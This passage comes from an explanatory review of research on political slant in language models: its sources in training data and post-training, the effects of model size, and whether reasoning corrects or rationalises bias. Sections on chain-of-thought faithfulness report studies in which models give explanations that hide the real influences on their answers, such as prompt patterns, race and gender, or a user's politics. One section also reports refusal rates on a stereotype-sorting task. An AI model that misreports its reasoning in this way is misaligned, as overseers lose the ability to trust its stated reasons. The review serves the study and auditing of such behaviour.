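| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Sample responses | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is more lopsided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because the labelling models missed more of the left-leaning ones in tests.

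Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining collection, so most of the match existed before post-training.

This is weaker evidence about the source of the slant than it looks, because the pretraining collections' positions correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one collection, and that collection correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate with the second at 0.77 or more, even if the model was never trained on it. The figures therefore can't establish that a model took its positions from its own training text. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

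### Slant added after pretraining

Early evidence that human feedback matters came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 American poll questions to nine models and scored how closely the answers matched those of different groups, with 1 for a perfect match. Here are the scores for one of OpenAI's base models, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback:

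| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model is further from every group than the base model is, partly because its answers vary less than people's do. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. The base model was about equally close to liberals and conservatives, but the tuned model was closer to liberals because it had moved furthest from conservatives. OpenAI had not fully described how it made these models, so human feedback may not be the only difference between them.

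Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region. This fits the earlier finding that a model's portrayal of political figures tends to reflect where the model was made. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from near neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

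With only seven families, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight, but a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence. A base model may also have a preference that doesn't appear when it has to choose between "A" and "B", as Bladon and Bent acknowledge.

Their title seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found the same lean before and after post-training. But a model could absorb positions on welfare or migration from web text and only come to favor one side in international disputes during post-training. Post-training could also make an existing tendency easier to measure, since base models often don't answer the question.

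### Does training for truthfulness push a model left?

Post-training might create a slant even if nobody involved has a political preference. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*). They used 12 combinations of four datasets of true and false statements and three base model sizes, and removed the little political content they found in the data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

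The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The reward models gave clearly higher scores to left-leaning statements on labour unions, but to right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

Many of the political statements are about what ought to happen, which a collection of scientific facts can't settle, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the left is right more often. Left-leaning statements may also sound more like true ones. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern for one of the four collections, so wording explains at most part of it. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left's versions more convincing.

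The result is relevant to reasoning models because their training also rewards correct answers. But learning to solve equations is quite different from learning to rate statements, so the result is only a reason to check reasoning models for a similar shift.

### What model size explains

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting guide. They calculated each model's agreement with five parties in parliament, gave each party seats in proportion to that agreement, and averaged the parties' positions from −1 (the Left Party) to +1 (the far-right AfD). Suppose a model agrees 70 per cent with the Left Party, the Social Democrats and the Greens, 50 per cent with the Christian Democrats and 40 per cent with the AfD. Its score is

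(0.7 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / 3.0 = −0.13,

or 13 per cent to the left. The average lean was 9 per cent for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14 per cent for those with 32 billion and 22 per cent for larger ones.

The scale follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens at zero, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The sample is also small. Model size can't be the origin of a slant, because extra parameters have no political content until they are trained. As with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, larger models may just answer consistently enough for a lean to appear.

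The medium-sized models were DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, both trained to reason. Their scores fall between those of the smaller and larger chat models, about where we would expect from their size alone. Two models are too few to rule out an effect of reasoning, but their scores show no sign of a large one in either direction.

### Two predictions about reasoning

The argument that reasoning corrects a slant has four premises:

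1. The model can produce good arguments for the side it doesn't favour.
2. When it answers at once, those arguments have little effect on the answer, and neither do the rules on balance that it learned in post-training.
3. Reasoning brings the arguments and rules into the text.
4. The final answer depends on that text.

Paired-prompt tests support the first premise, since models that lean left can still write good essays defending right-wing positions. The other three are harder to establish. A model might recall an objection and then dismiss it, or present both sides fairly and still give the answer it would have given anyway.

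The opposing argument is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if its training made one side's arguments more probable, they will also be more probable in the reasoning. The model may also strongly favour an answer before it writes anything, and then write reasoning that leads to that answer. On this view, the slant remains after reasoning, and it grows if the one-sided text makes the favoured answer even more likely.

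A model might oppose rent control in 70 per cent of runs when it answers without reasoning. If it reasons first and each answer follows its reasoning text, the lean weakens when 55 per cent of the texts conclude against the policy and strengthens when 90 per cent do. If the answers don't depend on the texts, the share stays at 70 per cent, however balanced the texts are.

A score taken with and without reasoning can show which of these happened, but not why. For that, a tester also has to read the text or interfere with it:

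| Observation | What it favours |
| :- | :- |
| The text raises objections to the model's usual side, and the answer moves when they appear | Correction |
| The text covers both sides, but the answer almost never changes | Justification, unless one side's case really is stronger |
| The model defends the same side in two cases by using a principle in one and rejecting it in the other | Justification |
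| The tester replaces the text with the other side's case, and the answer stays the same | Reasoning that has no effect, so it can neither correct nor strengthen the slant |

### What models write before they answer

*PoliticsBench*, the role-play test in which models rarely switched sides, has the most direct evidence on political content. It tested eight models on 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a higher minimum wage. At each of four stages, each model wrote about 400 words of "thoughts and feelings" and then a response. Most models argued both sides in the "thinking" part and settled on a compromise. Grok was the main exception, and Gemini sometimes was too. In the minimum-wage scenario, GPT-5.4 mini gave more weight to a living wage but added that the shop owner's position mattered.

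On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average score moved by only 0.61 points between the first stage and the last. Commitment to a position, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged 4.47 during the scenarios and 3.08 when the models answered a direct question. The correction argument depends on models recalling counterarguments, and they did, but their overall lean hardly changed.

This is only limited evidence against correction. The "thinking" was role-play requested by the prompt, and there was no version without it. The lean is also uncertain. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39 points to the left, but the model graders also scored a deliberately balanced response, written by the researchers, as 15.5 points left. If that offset applies throughout, several models were only about 10 points left of a balanced answer.

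Researchers can study DeepSeek-R1's reasoning because it is open to read. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) examine this reasoning in several areas, including cultural and safety questions. They find that R1 tends to return to framings of a problem it has already explored, which keeps it from exploring others. Longer reasoning therefore does not necessarily contain more counterarguments. The comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and with Amazon's version concern its answers on sensitive subjects, not its reasoning.

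#### Extra reasoning about unexpected pairings

The length of a model's reasoning can reveal an association that the answer can't. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people usually take longer to sort words when the categories contradict a stereotype. They told three reasoning models to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and counted the reasoning tokens used for each name.

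OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens for the unexpected pairings in nine of ten tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight. Some tests, such as pairing insects with pleasant words, did not involve social groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern on race and gender. It used about 67 more tokens per name when told to pair men with careers than with family. Claude also refused 21 per cent of requests, compared with 6 per cent for o3-mini and a single request for R1. Lee and Lai link the reversal to Claude's safety training, which seems to make it reason more when a task looks like stereotyping.

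The results for o3-mini and R1 fit a premise of the justification argument, that associations from training also affect the reasoning. Claude's result fits the idea that learned rules can become active while a model reasons. Neither result shows how the answer would be affected, because the instructions dictated it. The test also did not cover party politics.

#### Reasoning that corrects only some associations

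*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* did let the answers vary. Models matched words such as "salary" and "wedding" with a man's or a woman's name, and did the same for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means that every match followed the stereotype:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
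| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the best evidence for correction because the researchers changed only the thinking setting, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models. When they repeated the test with words that are neutral in meaning but usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause", reasoning did not produce a similar reduction.

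Reasoning probably lets a model apply rules it has already learned about stereotypes. If it weakened associations in general, both kinds should have faded. The effect was largest for well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt, and absent for skin tone and body weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many other uses. If the same is true of politics, reasoning should reduce slant mainly on topics that the model identifies as politically contested and that its developer trained it to treat evenly.

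### Why the stated reasons may not be the operative ones

Reading a model's reasoning text is only useful if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues challenged the assumption that it does in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place for the next question, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), the models changed their arguments to fit the biased answer.

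Another of their experiments is closer to politics. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that the race and gender of the people in a story determined the model's guess about them, but its explanation cited other details. A reader would have seen a plausible argument and no sign of bias.

Those were chat models using prompted reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a later study in which reasoning models mentioned what influenced them substantially more often. But the improvement is uneven. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that when researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. On a set of logic puzzles, R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

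Reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, and that argument might then determine the answer. Even so, an auditor who relied on the text would not learn that the hint had prompted the argument.

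#### Preferences that leave no trace

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open reasoning models by giving them information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in retrieved text such as an email. One of the five preferences was political, either liberal or conservative. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

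When the information came from a retrieved source, all 15 models more often gave answers that matched the preference without stating a decision to follow it. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since each preference has only two sides, but coincidence alone would not explain why the source mattered. Searching the reasoning for words like "conservative" will therefore miss cases, so a tester who wants to know whether a model adapts to a user's politics has to compare its answers with and without the information.

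#### Comparing opposite questions and changing the text

A tester can also look for justification by comparing answers to opposite questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) did this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions and found models that answered "no" to both versions, changing their arguments to fit. A political version might ask whether judges should strike down a popular gun law, and then whether they should strike down a popular abortion ban. A model that defends the voters' will in one case and individual rights in the other may be choosing its principle to suit a political side. There may also be a good legal reason to treat the cases differently, so the tester would need many pairs.

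Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model passed if its original and new outputs were both coherent and the insertion changed either its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning. An output that changed course still counted as coherent if it identified the flaw that justified the change. A model therefore failed if it rejected the inserted argument and kept its original conclusion and answer. Across 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems, 49.7 per cent of outputs failed, mostly because the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model gave.

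Failures were more common in mathematics and code than in legal decisions and paper reviews, which are closer to political argument. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to audit political reasoning by reading it. But Han and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, can make reasoning text less faithful even when accuracy stays the same.

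Consistency between a model's arguments and its answer fits both predictions. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that asking models for a justification brought their stated support for a policy closer to their assessments of the arguments for and against it. The arguments may have determined the support, or the model may have chosen arguments to match it.

### Training a model to reason towards a chosen view

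Developers can also reward a model for reasoning its way to a particular political position. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate copy of a model to answer like each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. The model wrote a short argument before each answer. It earned 1 point if the answer matched the person's or party's real one and up to 1 more for using the required format, and it lost 0.01 points for every token by which the argument missed a target length. The reward did not depend on whether the argument was sound or balanced.

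One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a right-wing American's answers. Before training, the model disagreed with the statement that unequal chances in life are not really a big problem, and the reason it gave was that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training, it agreed with the statement. Its explanation still appealed to opportunity, but now it was that some inequality rewards hard work and that what matters is access to basic necessities and opportunities.

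The researchers tested each copy on questions it had not seen in training. The table gives average F1 scores, here out of 100, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random answers | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers shown in the prompt | 56.0 | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Training on sample arguments | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Sample arguments, then rewards | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |

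Adding rewards helped with the Swiss and German data but not with the American voters. The title overstates what the experiment shows about reasoning, because the sample arguments also taught the model to reason. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers would have needed a version with the same rewards but no written argument. They also tested each Swiss or American copy of the model on only 12 questions.

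Still, the trained copies matched their profiles better than random answers did, and they showed no overall shift to the left. On a map of Swiss politics, the copies of left-wing and centrist candidates were somewhat to the right of the real candidates, and those of right-wing candidates were somewhat to the left. Overall, the copies were closer to the centre-right than the real candidates were.

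The copies usually imitated left-wing profiles more accurately than right-wing ones. To test whether a slant in the original model explained this, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and retrained the copies. If the slant were the whole explanation, right-wing candidates with reversed answers should have become about as easy to imitate as left-wing candidates had been. They became easier, but not that easy, while left-wing candidates with reversed answers became about as hard as right-wing candidates had been. The model's slant may therefore explain part of the difference, but something about the right-wing candidates' combinations of answers also seems to make them harder to learn.
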